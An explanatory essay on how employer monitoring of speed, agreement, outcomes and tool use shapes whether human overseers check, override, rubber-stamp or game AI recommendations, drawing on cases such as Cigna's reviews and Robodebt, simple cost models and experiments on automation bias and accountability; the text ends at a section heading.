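# How employer surveillance shapes whether human overseers defer to AI

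## Human overseers and what employers record about them

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person checks a system's recommendations and can change or reject them. Insurers, hospitals, job centres and recruiters rely on it. The overseer is usually an employee, and employers record how many cases employees close, how long each case takes, how often they agree with the software and whether their decisions hold up. Raises, bonuses and dismissals can depend on those records. An overseer who doubts a recommendation therefore has to consider how rejecting it will affect their own figures, as well as the case itself.

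The American health insurer Cigna offers a detailed example, although the recommendations came from nurses rather than software. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Debby Day, a staff physician, reviewed requests for payment. Nurses could approve payment themselves, but many states require a doctor to make the final decision on a denial, so the files that nurses had marked for denial went to doctors like Day. She could accept a denial by pasting in wording the nurse had prepared, which Day and another former reviewer said people at Cigna called "click and close". Day read the medical records instead and found mistakes. One nurse had recommended against paying for a neck ultrasound when the patient had injured a hip.

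Cigna tracked its doctors' speed in a monthly spreadsheet, which it shared with more than 70 of them. The spreadsheet listed how many cases each doctor had handled, and every type of case had a "handle time", which was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna called this the average time its doctors took, but Day and others understood it as a maximum. Rucker and Armstrong found that they could reproduce the scores of 87 per cent of the doctors on the list by multiplying the number of cases by the minutes allotted to each, then dividing by the time worked. Under that formula, a doctor who handled only advance approval requests and spent eight minutes on each would score 50 per cent. In October 2020 Cigna told Day to reach at least 70 per cent or risk dismissal. If the same formula applied then, she had a little under six minutes for each of these requests. She asked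 how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell her.

Cigna disputes much of this account. It said that its doctors may not rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, and that approving a claim is quicker than denying one. The last point matters because a speed target pushes reviewers towards whichever answer takes fewer steps. If the denial letter is already written, accepting the denial is quicker. But if a denial leads to phone calls and a further review, as Cigna says, it is quicker to overrule the nurse and pay.

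Software vendors sell the same arrangement with a model in place of the nurse. In one such tool, staff review images that a model has already sorted. The tool's help page, *Team Productivity*, lists what an administrator can see about the team: the number of decisions reviewed, the average time to resolve one, each person's productivity, and an "agreement rate", which is how often reviewers agree with the model.

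### What real oversight needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices EU institutions' use of personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, puts more weight on purpose. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and that is effective insofar as it makes harms rarer or less severe. Merely holding a place in the approval chain meets neither definition. A human overseer, then, is a person whose job includes checking an automated system's output and who may change or reject it. An override is a decision by that person that departs from the system's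 recommendation.

Both works draw on Sterz and colleagues (2024), who hold that an overseer must have four things to be effective: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a problem), self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) explains self-control as being in charge of one's own conduct, and so not tired or drunk. The EDPS replaces self-control with agency, which means that the overseer must be able to override the system when appropriate. The condition then concerns how the employer treats the overseer rather than the overseer's own state.

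These lists amount to information, skill, time, authority and independence. Gaube and colleagues treat the use of information and skill as a problem of signal detection. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. How the overseer reads the cues depends partly on the consequences they expect from errors and interventions. An employer's records can affect this reading, since an overseer who faces negative consequences for each override will want stronger evidence before making one.

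Too little time can make oversight ineffective, even without any threat from an employer. Faas and colleagues gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exam exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Independence is harder to observe. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) gives an invented but plausible example in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). A firm that assesses claims for insurers tells its assessors and the designers of its algorithm not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even if the assessors have every file they need and enough time to read it, that instruction limits how far their reading can change the decision.

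### Authority on paper

The EDPS lists the belief that operators have the authority to decide among the flawed assumptions behind many oversight schemes. An overseer may have a button for rejecting a recommendation but not press it for fear of the consequences, particularly if the system later proves right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) tests authority by whether overriding the system harms an overseer's career under a throughput metric, which counts the cases handled in a given time.

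Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined their level of support. Advisers had the formal right to change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that local managers in some offices discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, so it is unclear from this case how much the managers' disapproval alone deterred them from making changes.

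Australia's Robodebt scheme comes closer to isolating the employer's influence. From 2016 to 2019, it matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff had the power to stop a notice and, according to the EDPS, understood enough to use it. Many still processed notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. These are case histories, and the EDPS does not try to measure how often fear or targets keep overseers from intervening.

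### Four kinds of record

Speed monitoring records how long a worker takes or how many cases the worker closes, as Cigna's spreadsheet did. It rewards finishing cases quickly, so it also rewards accepting the AI's recommendation when that is less work than overriding it. This is the case in most software, where accepting takes one click and overriding requires an explanation.

Agreement monitoring, such as the image-review tool's agreement rate, records how often a worker's decisions match the system's recommendations. Workers are safest agreeing if managers treat disagreement as error, but safest adding a few rejections if managers suspect that high agreement means idleness. The same record can also serve as a safeguard. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to log every override and the reasons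 for it, which lets auditors see whether anyone ever disagrees with the system. Such logging also makes overriding slightly more work than accepting, which may be why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a documented reason for agreement as well.

With outcome monitoring, the employer records whether decisions turned out right. In X-ray security screening, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts images of fictional dangerous items at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. This rewards looking carefully. It works because the employer planted the item and knows the right answer. For an insurance claim or a welfare decision, the answer may come months later through an appeal, or never. An employer that learns about only some kinds of mistakes will teach its staff to avoid those kinds.

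In use monitoring, an employer records how much a worker uses AI tools. A software firm, for example, might count the requests each programmer sends to a coding assistant in a week. This count rewards programmers for opening the tool and accepting its suggestions. A programmer who read a suggestion, found a fault and wrote the code by hand could appear to lag behind.

### Being monitored and being the check

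A person can be monitored by software and also be responsible for checking software. Call centres have both roles. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3 per cent of respondents to a survey in British telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with software that scores the emotional tone of the call. Union representatives say these scores can move variable pay by up to 40 per cent. The worker on the phone is monitored, and a manager who can correct a mistaken score provides the check. EU law will require this kind of check for such systems from December 2027. Workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct scores and workers could challenge them.

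The manager may well be monitored through a dashboard too. Gaube and colleagues point out that "overseer" describes a role, not an individual, so a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system also oversees it when she corrects its output. An appeal procedure helps a worker with an unfair score but does little for a manager whose own targets leave no time to hear the appeal.

People in several occupations oversee an automated system while their employer monitors them. A driver supervises a driver-assistance system while telematics devices send the vehicle's location, speed and driving events to the employer. A dispatcher accepts or changes the assignments that software proposes, while being timed. Case workers, such as the Polish advisers, confirm or alter a classification. Line managers decide what to do when an algorithm flags someone on their team. In another of the AP's examples, the software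 marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the human assessor quickly notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. Medical reviewers like Day approve or refuse treatment on somebody else's recommendation.

### Deference, rubber-stamping, resistance and gaming

Deference is accepting the system's recommendation, whether or not the overseer has checked it. Much deference is sensible, because a careful check often confirms that the system was right. Rubber-stamping is the narrower case of approving a recommendation without a check that could have changed the decision. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment, a hiring tool scores applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the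 red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore as automated decisions in law, even though the manager properly read other applications in the same round.

Resistance means rejecting recommendations or obstructing the monitoring because the overseer objects to the system or to the employer's use of it, regardless of the merits of the case. In a log of decisions, these rejections can look like diligence. Gaming means meeting the measured target while defeating its purpose. For example, an overseer might alter the inputs until the system gives the answer they wanted. The log will record this as agreement, which can look like trust in the system.

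### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of recommendations that an overseer or group of overseers rejects or changes, and it is the easiest figure for managers and auditors to obtain. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS comments that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also questions whether the officers were exercising their own judgement.

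Simple arithmetic shows why the number cannot settle it. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that the overseer overrides, and *f* the share of right ones that the overseer overrides by mistake. Then:

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An overseer who reads everything and catches every error overrides 50 recommendations, a rate of 5 per cent. A colleague who reads nothing and rejects every twentieth recommendation to look busy has the same override rate, but on average catches only two or three of the errors and rejects 47 or 48 correct recommendations.

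The override rate becomes informative once the system's error rate is known. If VioGén were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the officers, who overrode it in 5 per cent, could have been checking it perfectly. If it were wrong in 20 per cent, they could have caught at most a quarter of its errors.

A high rate is no more reliable as a sign of good work, since it may come from a bad system, a hard caseload or plain resistance. Hummingbird's *Where can I see my team's workload*, a help page for case-management software, gives the example of one investigator who escalates 70 per cent of first-stage reviews and another who escalates 30 per cent. The page suggests that the gap may signal inconsistent approaches, but the two may also have received different cases.

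The Dutch data protection authority (AP) recommends tracking rejections as a starting point for evaluation, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean oversight is desirable, and calls for reviewing individual cases alongside the metrics. The most direct response to a suspiciously low rejection rate is to have someone else decide afresh a sample of the cases where the overseer agreed with the AI.

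### Automation bias

Even proof that overseers rubber-stamp AI output would not show that their employer caused it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue without looking for contrary evidence or in spite of it, can arise without pressure from an employer. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI system's suggested score. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced readers were susceptible too. As the EDPS describes it, the experiment compared good advice with bad advice, not different pay schemes, so the fall can be explained without reference to an employer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This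 figure does not show how common errors were.

Employer pressure and automation bias can also work together. Time-critical conditions can make the bias worse, according to work by Cummings (2017) on decision support in aviation, cited by the EDPS. A quota might therefore increase deference even among overseers who don't fear punishment, because it leaves them less time to find contrary evidence. To separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of the machine's advice, a researcher has to keep the system and the cases the same and change only what the employer records or rewards.

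## Models of when a monitored reviewer accepts the machine's answer

That comparison is easiest to make on paper. Suppose a reviewer has looked at a case and believes that the system's recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. Following a wrong recommendation costs her *F* in blame, and overriding a correct one costs her *V*. Every override, right or wrong, also costs her *k*, which stands for the extra paperwork and the harm to any metric that counts disagreement against her. Accepting then has an expected cost of *p* × *F*, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *V* + *k*. Overriding is the cheaper choice when:

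*p* > (*V* + *k*) / (*F* + *V*)

The units are only illustrative, since multiplying all three costs by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged.

| Blame for following a wrong answer (*F*) | Blame for a mistaken override (*V*) | Cost of any override (*k*) | She overrides when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.29 |

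If wrongly accepting a recommendation and wrongly overriding one do equal harm to the patient or claimant, the reviewer should override whenever the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. She does so if she is blamed equally for both errors and overriding takes no extra work. If overriding requires a little paperwork, she accepts a recommendation that she thinks is 55 per cent likely to be wrong.

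Unequal blame has a larger effect. The worker may be penalised more, or less, for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly following it. With *F* at 4, *V* at 10 and *k* at 2, she accepts recommendations that she thinks are 80 per cent likely to be wrong. With *F* at 10, *V* at 4 and no paperwork, she overrides recommendations that she thinks are 70 per cent likely to be right, so she overrides too often. If *k* is larger than *F*, the threshold rises above 1, and she accepts even when she is certain of an error.

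*F* and *V* depend on both what the employer finds out and how harshly it punishes. A penalty of 50 for one in ten accepted errors gives the same expected penalty per error as a penalty of 5 for every accepted error.

The reviewer's *p* can also be wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people respond too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimate the precision of their own information. A reviewer who does this may override the AI too often even if her employer has set the costs correctly.

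### Recommendations as reference points

A mistake may be worse for a reviewer simply because she went against advice. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who chooses between a safe and a risky action after an algorithm recommends one, for example a judge deciding whether to jail or release a defendant. Every error carries a loss, and an error made against the recommendation carries an additional personal loss.

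Suppose a judge suffers a loss of 10 if she wrongly jails someone and the same loss if she wrongly releases someone. She then releases any defendant whose chance of offending or failing to appear is 50 per cent or less. If the algorithm recommends jail, and a release that goes wrong against this advice would add another 10 to her loss, her threshold falls to 10 / (10 + 10 + 10). She now releases only defendants whose chance she puts at a third or less, and her estimate already takes the algorithm's information into account.

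McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons for the additional penalty. Going against advice can bring audits, lawsuits or a backlash when the outcome is bad. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they may measure losses relative to the recommendation. An employer can remove the first reason by changing whom it audits, but the second might remain even if nobody were watching.

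One of their examples shows how much information this can waste. The judge and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing someone are equally bad, a judge working alone is wrong in 25 per cent of cases. With an algorithm that recommends jail whenever its number is above one half, she is wrong in only 12.5 per cent. If she never dares to release against the advice, she is wrong in 18.75 per cent. If she never departs from the advice in either direction, the error rate returns to 25 per cent, because her number no longer affects the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings any recommendation makes decisions worse than having none. They suggest that the algorithm should withhold its advice when its prediction is uncertain.

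These models predict that the additional penalty for overriding the machine will fall mostly on risky choices. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against the machine's advice may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. A manager who turns down a good applicant rarely hears about it, because nobody sees how well the applicant would have performed. If so, reviewers will override the machine fairly freely to be more cautious, but much less often to take a risk.

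### Paying for the check

So far the reviewer has already formed a view of the case, which itself takes effort. Let *e* be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the probability that a check finds an error if there is one, and *c* the cost of a check. Assume that she accepts whatever she has not checked, and that when she finds an error she is certain of it, so she has no mistaken overrides to fear. Each error she finds saves her *F* but costs her *k*. Checking pays when:

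*e* × *d* × (*F* − *k*) > *c*

If a check finds 80 per cent of errors and costs 0.2, and *k* is zero, *F* must exceed 5 when the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and 25 when it is wrong in 1 per cent. A speed target that doubles the cost of each check raises these thresholds to 10 and 50.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 to her, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and she is right 90 per cent of the time. Solving the problem herself gains her 1 more on average than accepting the AI's answer. If the effort outweighs that gain, she will accept the AI's answer even though her own is more likely to be right.

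Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a human-AI contracting paradox, in which a firm must pay people more to check an AI system as the system becomes more reliable. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may then give up on supervised AI even where supervised AI would produce the best results. The firm might limit its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

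The price rises so steeply because firms usually can't see how carefully someone has checked. They can pay for correct results instead, but most results are correct without the reviewer's help. Suppose a firm pays a bonus for each correct case and the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The check described above then raises the chance of a correct result by only 0.8 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed 25 to outweigh the 0.2 of effort that the check takes. A reviewer who checks collects the bonus in 99.8 per cent of cases, so the firm pays about 25 per case for 0.2 worth of effort.

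Penalties look cheaper because an employer imposes them only when something goes wrong, but most employers can do nothing worse than dismiss someone. If the required *F* is greater than what the reviewer would lose by being dismissed, no threat will be enough.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result for employers that can pay bonuses but not impose fines. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and workers are risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*e* as the error rate *e* falls. More complicated rules based on accuracy may slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit. Ordinary spot checks don't solve the problem, because the AI is nearly always right in the cases the employer inspects.

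Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer on a random share of tasks and pay a bonus only when the worker corrects one of these planted errors. In a simple version of their model, a worker's effort is her chance of catching an error, from 0 to 1, and costs her half its square. If the employer plants errors in 5 per cent of tasks and pays 10 for each one corrected, a risk-neutral worker chooses an effort of 0.5. She then catches half of the AI's real errors, however rare they are, and the bonuses cost 0.25 per task. Threat Image Projection in airport screening uses the same principle. The method depends on workers being unable to tell planted errors from real ones, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge is an important practical question.

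Checking also takes less effort if reviewers know where to look. Suppose a system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, but all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of those cases. In that tenth the error rate is 10 per cent, and *F* needs to exceed only 2.5. This is why Knowledge at Wharton recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Agarwal and colleagues would let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident, and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction.

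The reviewer's effort, though, depends on the error rate she believes the AI has. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore models workers who misjudge what AI can do and whose choice of effort determines whether a better system improves joint results.

### Measured tasks and unmeasured ones

Checking also competes with the rest of the job for the reviewer's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They discuss a dispute over paying teachers by test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

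Their proof uses a building contractor whose client can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is attentive to detail. They assume people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks. Once the client offers any bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor focuses only on speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the client does best to pay a fixed sum with no bonus, even with a good measure of timeliness.

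Employers usually measure how many cases a reviewer closes but not how carefully she reads them. A reviewer on a fixed salary may read the file because that is her job. A bonus for closing cases gives her a reason to stop, even if the employer never discourages reading. This result depends on the two tasks competing for her attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding a measured task becomes more attractive if doing it makes the unmeasured one easier, but closing cases faster seems unlikely to make careful reading easier.

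Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add the option of doing the task by hand. The worker can also give it to AI, with or without checking the result. She weighs her effort against her own stake in success, which is normally smaller than the institution's. In this model, small differences between workers can lead to abrupt changes in behaviour.

In the model's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. Using the AI unchecked lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4. Among people who are bad at spotting AI errors, someone for whom the effort of the task is equivalent to losing 1.3 will do it by hand, while someone for whom it is equivalent to losing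 1.5 will leave it entirely to the AI.

If the AI's success rate rises to 70 per cent, a worker loses only 0.7 by handing over the task, so one who would spend 1 in effort doing it by hand now delegates it. The AI's improvement therefore lowers her success rate from 75 to 70 per cent. People who are good at checking can gain from the same improvement. In extensions of the model, Huang and colleagues find that time limits can push workers towards delegating or checking less, and that rewarding visible checking leads more of them to check.

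They also show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on a clinician who diagnosed patients with and without AI. Without the AI, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With it, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The drop in matches is consistent with the model, but a difference of two cases is weak evidence.

### When gaming is cheaper than overriding

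Instead of overriding the system, a reviewer might game it, for example by describing a patient's symptoms as more severe until the software recommends treatment. Let *g* be the burden of gaming the system, including the effort and the risk that someone notices. If the blame for a wrong decision is the same either way, the reviewer is better off gaming the system than overriding it whenever *g* is less than *k*.

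A reviewer also needs less certainty that the system is wrong to game it than to override it. With *F* at 4, *V* at 10 and *k* at 2, she overrides only if she thinks the system is at least 86 per cent likely to be wrong. If *g* is 0.5, she will alter the inputs when she thinks that likelihood is above 75 per cent. Altering them may be worthwhile even when *g* is somewhat higher than *k*, because the log will record her decision as the system's recommendation, which may spare her the heavier blame for a mistaken override.

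In bank lending, employees have gamed a rating system for their own benefit. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications rated only on hard information, without the loan officer's personal judgement. Officers whose pay depended on the volume of loans manipulated the ratings significantly. In an earlier working paper, Berg and colleagues found that officers entered applications repeatedly to get them over the cut-off. Loans with more of these attempts were more likely to default, so it is unlikely that the officers were mainly rescuing good applicants whom the software had misjudged.

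### The moral crumple zone

*F* and *V* also depend on whom people blame when an automated system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

This can push an overseer in either direction. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps the automatic safety system had started. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and the readings they relied on were misleading. Newspapers blamed human error, and a journalist later said the plant would have been saved if the operators had left it alone. An operator who learns from this will expect a high *V* and hesitate to intervene. After a self-driving Uber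 car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had not braked in time. Another safety driver might expect a high *F* and take over at the slightest doubt.

If people blame the overseer whatever she does, *F* and *V* rise together. Raising both from 10 to 20, with *k* at 2, lowers the threshold for overriding from 0.60 to 0.55 and makes checking more worthwhile. But blame can't make her check effectively if she lacks the information to find errors. In the earlier example, where the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a check finds 80 per cent of errors, *F* had to exceed 5 for checking to be worthwhile. If a check finds only 10 per cent of errors, *F* must exceed 40.

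Elish drew on accident reports and press coverage, so her cases show who was publicly blamed but not how other operators responded. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced the fault to the software after months of inquiry.

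Fear of blame can also keep people from using AI at all. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors whose reimbursement rewards using AI but who may be liable for its failures. Liability meant to protect disadvantaged patients can lead doctors to use AI less when treating them.

### Predictions for each kind of monitoring

Speed monitoring penalizes time spent checking, so it should reduce checking regardless of whether accepting or overriding is faster. It also raises *k* if overriding is slower. If accepting is slower, as Cigna said of denials, *k* is negative. When *F* and *V* are both 10 and *k* is −2, the threshold falls to 0.40 and the reviewer overrides too often.

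Monitoring how often reviewers agree with the machine raises *k*, the penalty for overriding it, when managers treat disagreement as error. Reviewers should then defer more, check less and, where they can alter the inputs, manipulate them to get the answer they want. If managers instead distrust high agreement, *k* is negative for the first few overrides, so reviewers benefit from making them whether or not they have read the cases.

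Outcome monitoring is the only one of the four that directly raises the penalty for accepting a wrong answer, so it gives the reviewer the best reason to check. It should work well when the employer sees both kinds of error and when errors are common enough or the employer plants some. An employer that learns only of mistaken overrides raises *V* alone, which encourages rubber-stamping, while one that learns only of mistaken acceptances encourages too many overrides. For instance, an insurer that counts successful appeals learns about wrongful denials but not about claims it should have refused, so its reviewers have reason to overrule recommended denials and pay.

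Monitoring whether workers use an AI tool gives them no added reason to check its answers. If the employer counts accepted suggestions, workers will probably accept more of them. If it counts only how often they open the tool, they can open it and ignore the answer, so the count may rise without any increase in deference.

Experiments have tested some of these incentives, but the predictions all assume a reviewer who acts alone to minimise her own costs. Professional ethics can work like an *F* that no employer imposes. A doctor may dread missing a serious illness even if nobody would find out, and Debby Day read the medical records at Cigna although her productivity score discouraged it. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The effort formula partly supports this warning, because a conscience strong enough to motivate checking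 at a 5 per cent error rate may be too weak at 1 per cent.

The models also leave out solidarity. A doctor who takes eight minutes over a case with a four-minute target looks slow, but if the target really is an average and all her colleagues also take eight minutes, it will rise to eight. Trust in the employer also matters. If a manager promises that overrides will not count against anyone, a reviewer who doesn't believe it will behave as if *k* were still high.

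## Experiments on accountability, pay and monitoring

Researchers have tested some of these predictions, mostly with students, online workers or freelancers, who have less to lose than an employee with a supervisor. Some of the earliest experiments used flight simulators.

### Accountability and automation bias

Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a simulated flying task that 80 students performed for course credit. They followed a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

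The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter followed it all six times. On average, students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when it was right 94 per cent of the time. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

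In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether airline-style accountability would reduce errors among pilots flying computerised cockpits in simulated scenarios. The demands that the experimenters imposed had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers went back to the data, the pilots' own sense of being accountable seemed to matter more, but a pilot who feels responsible may be more careful for other reasons.

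Students have responded more clearly to accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates tried to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested accountability as a remedy in 2000. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* says earlier research showed that accountability makes people who work with automation more engaged and less biased. In that paper's experiment, 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent and took longer over their decisions. Their task, though, was to coordinate with the AI, not to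 check it.

Experiments with newer AI have looked more at effort and pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, as the models predict for any increase in *k*, the cost of overriding. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people become less willing to admit ignorance after seeing AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they earn more for being accurate.

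Some of the automation bias in these studies may occur because participants have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who try to finish as many small tasks as possible and had no stake in the subject. All four studies that did not find the bias used specialists doing tasks that matched their expertise. But specialists also know more, so this comparison can't separate the effects of motivation and knowledge. The radiologists mentioned earlier were also susceptible to the bias despite their experience.

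### Judging the method or the result

Employers can ask staff to justify how they made a decision (process accountability) or hold them responsible only for how it turned out (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock and reports that laboratory studies tend to favour process accountability. People who expected to explain their method searched for information more thoroughly, gave more realistic probabilities and were less inclined to keep investing in failing projects. One explanation is that they felt safe as long as their method was defensible, whereas people judged on results became too anxious to think flexibly.

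Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability does so only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to someone they respect whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel they have to defend something they have already said or done. People who can't tell what the audience wants to hear have to anticipate objections from every side, which takes more thought than saying what the audience wants to hear.

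Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most of the laboratory studies didn't know which procedures their evaluators considered good, whereas employees can usually tell from their organisation's rules and routines. Accountability for process may then encourage employees to conform, even to a bad procedure. An overseer whose manager treats agreement with the software as good practice can defend almost any decision by pointing to the software.

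*Do the Right Thing* provides some evidence of this from people at work. It describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with professional staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla make a similar argument about algorithms in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. Managers who must report a decision to someone else may rely on an algorithm partly because they expect that person to value its advice. If so, *V*, the blame for a mistaken override, depends on what the audience thinks of the software. An overseer who answers to a sceptical audience might face more blame for following the software.

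Patil and colleagues have another objection to the laboratory findings. Participants who had to justify their process usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel valued, while many of those judged on results received only a bonus for being right. The wording of the request can also matter, since being asked to explain a conclusion feels different from being required to. A firm that demands a written reason for every override may therefore get a worse response than a laboratory that asks for one politely.

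Over a longer period, judging people by their results has worked better than the laboratory studies suggest. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a forecasting tournament in which more than a thousand people were randomly assigned to be held accountable for how they made their forecasts, how accurate those forecasts were, both or neither. Over ten months, they could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile, and revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The process group had to follow guidelines for good forecasting. The outcome group received the same guidelines but was judged only on accuracy.

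Chang and colleagues expected forecasters judged on their process to stick to standard practice, and those judged on results to experiment and learn. Forecasters judged on results were more accurate, and their lead grew over time, but those judged on process were better at sharing knowledge that helped others. The task involved no AI recommendations, but a similar difference could arise among overseers when a system starts to make a new kind of mistake that the official checklist doesn't cover.

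Forecasters, however, eventually learned what had happened in each case, which many overseers never do. The effect of accountability also depends on the task. According to Patil and colleagues' summary of three studies by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, 2011), outcome accountability worsened performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that people had to judge as a whole. Checking whether a claim meets six written criteria is closer to the first kind of task, and deciding whether a family is in danger is closer to the second.

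### Paying people to solve the problem themselves

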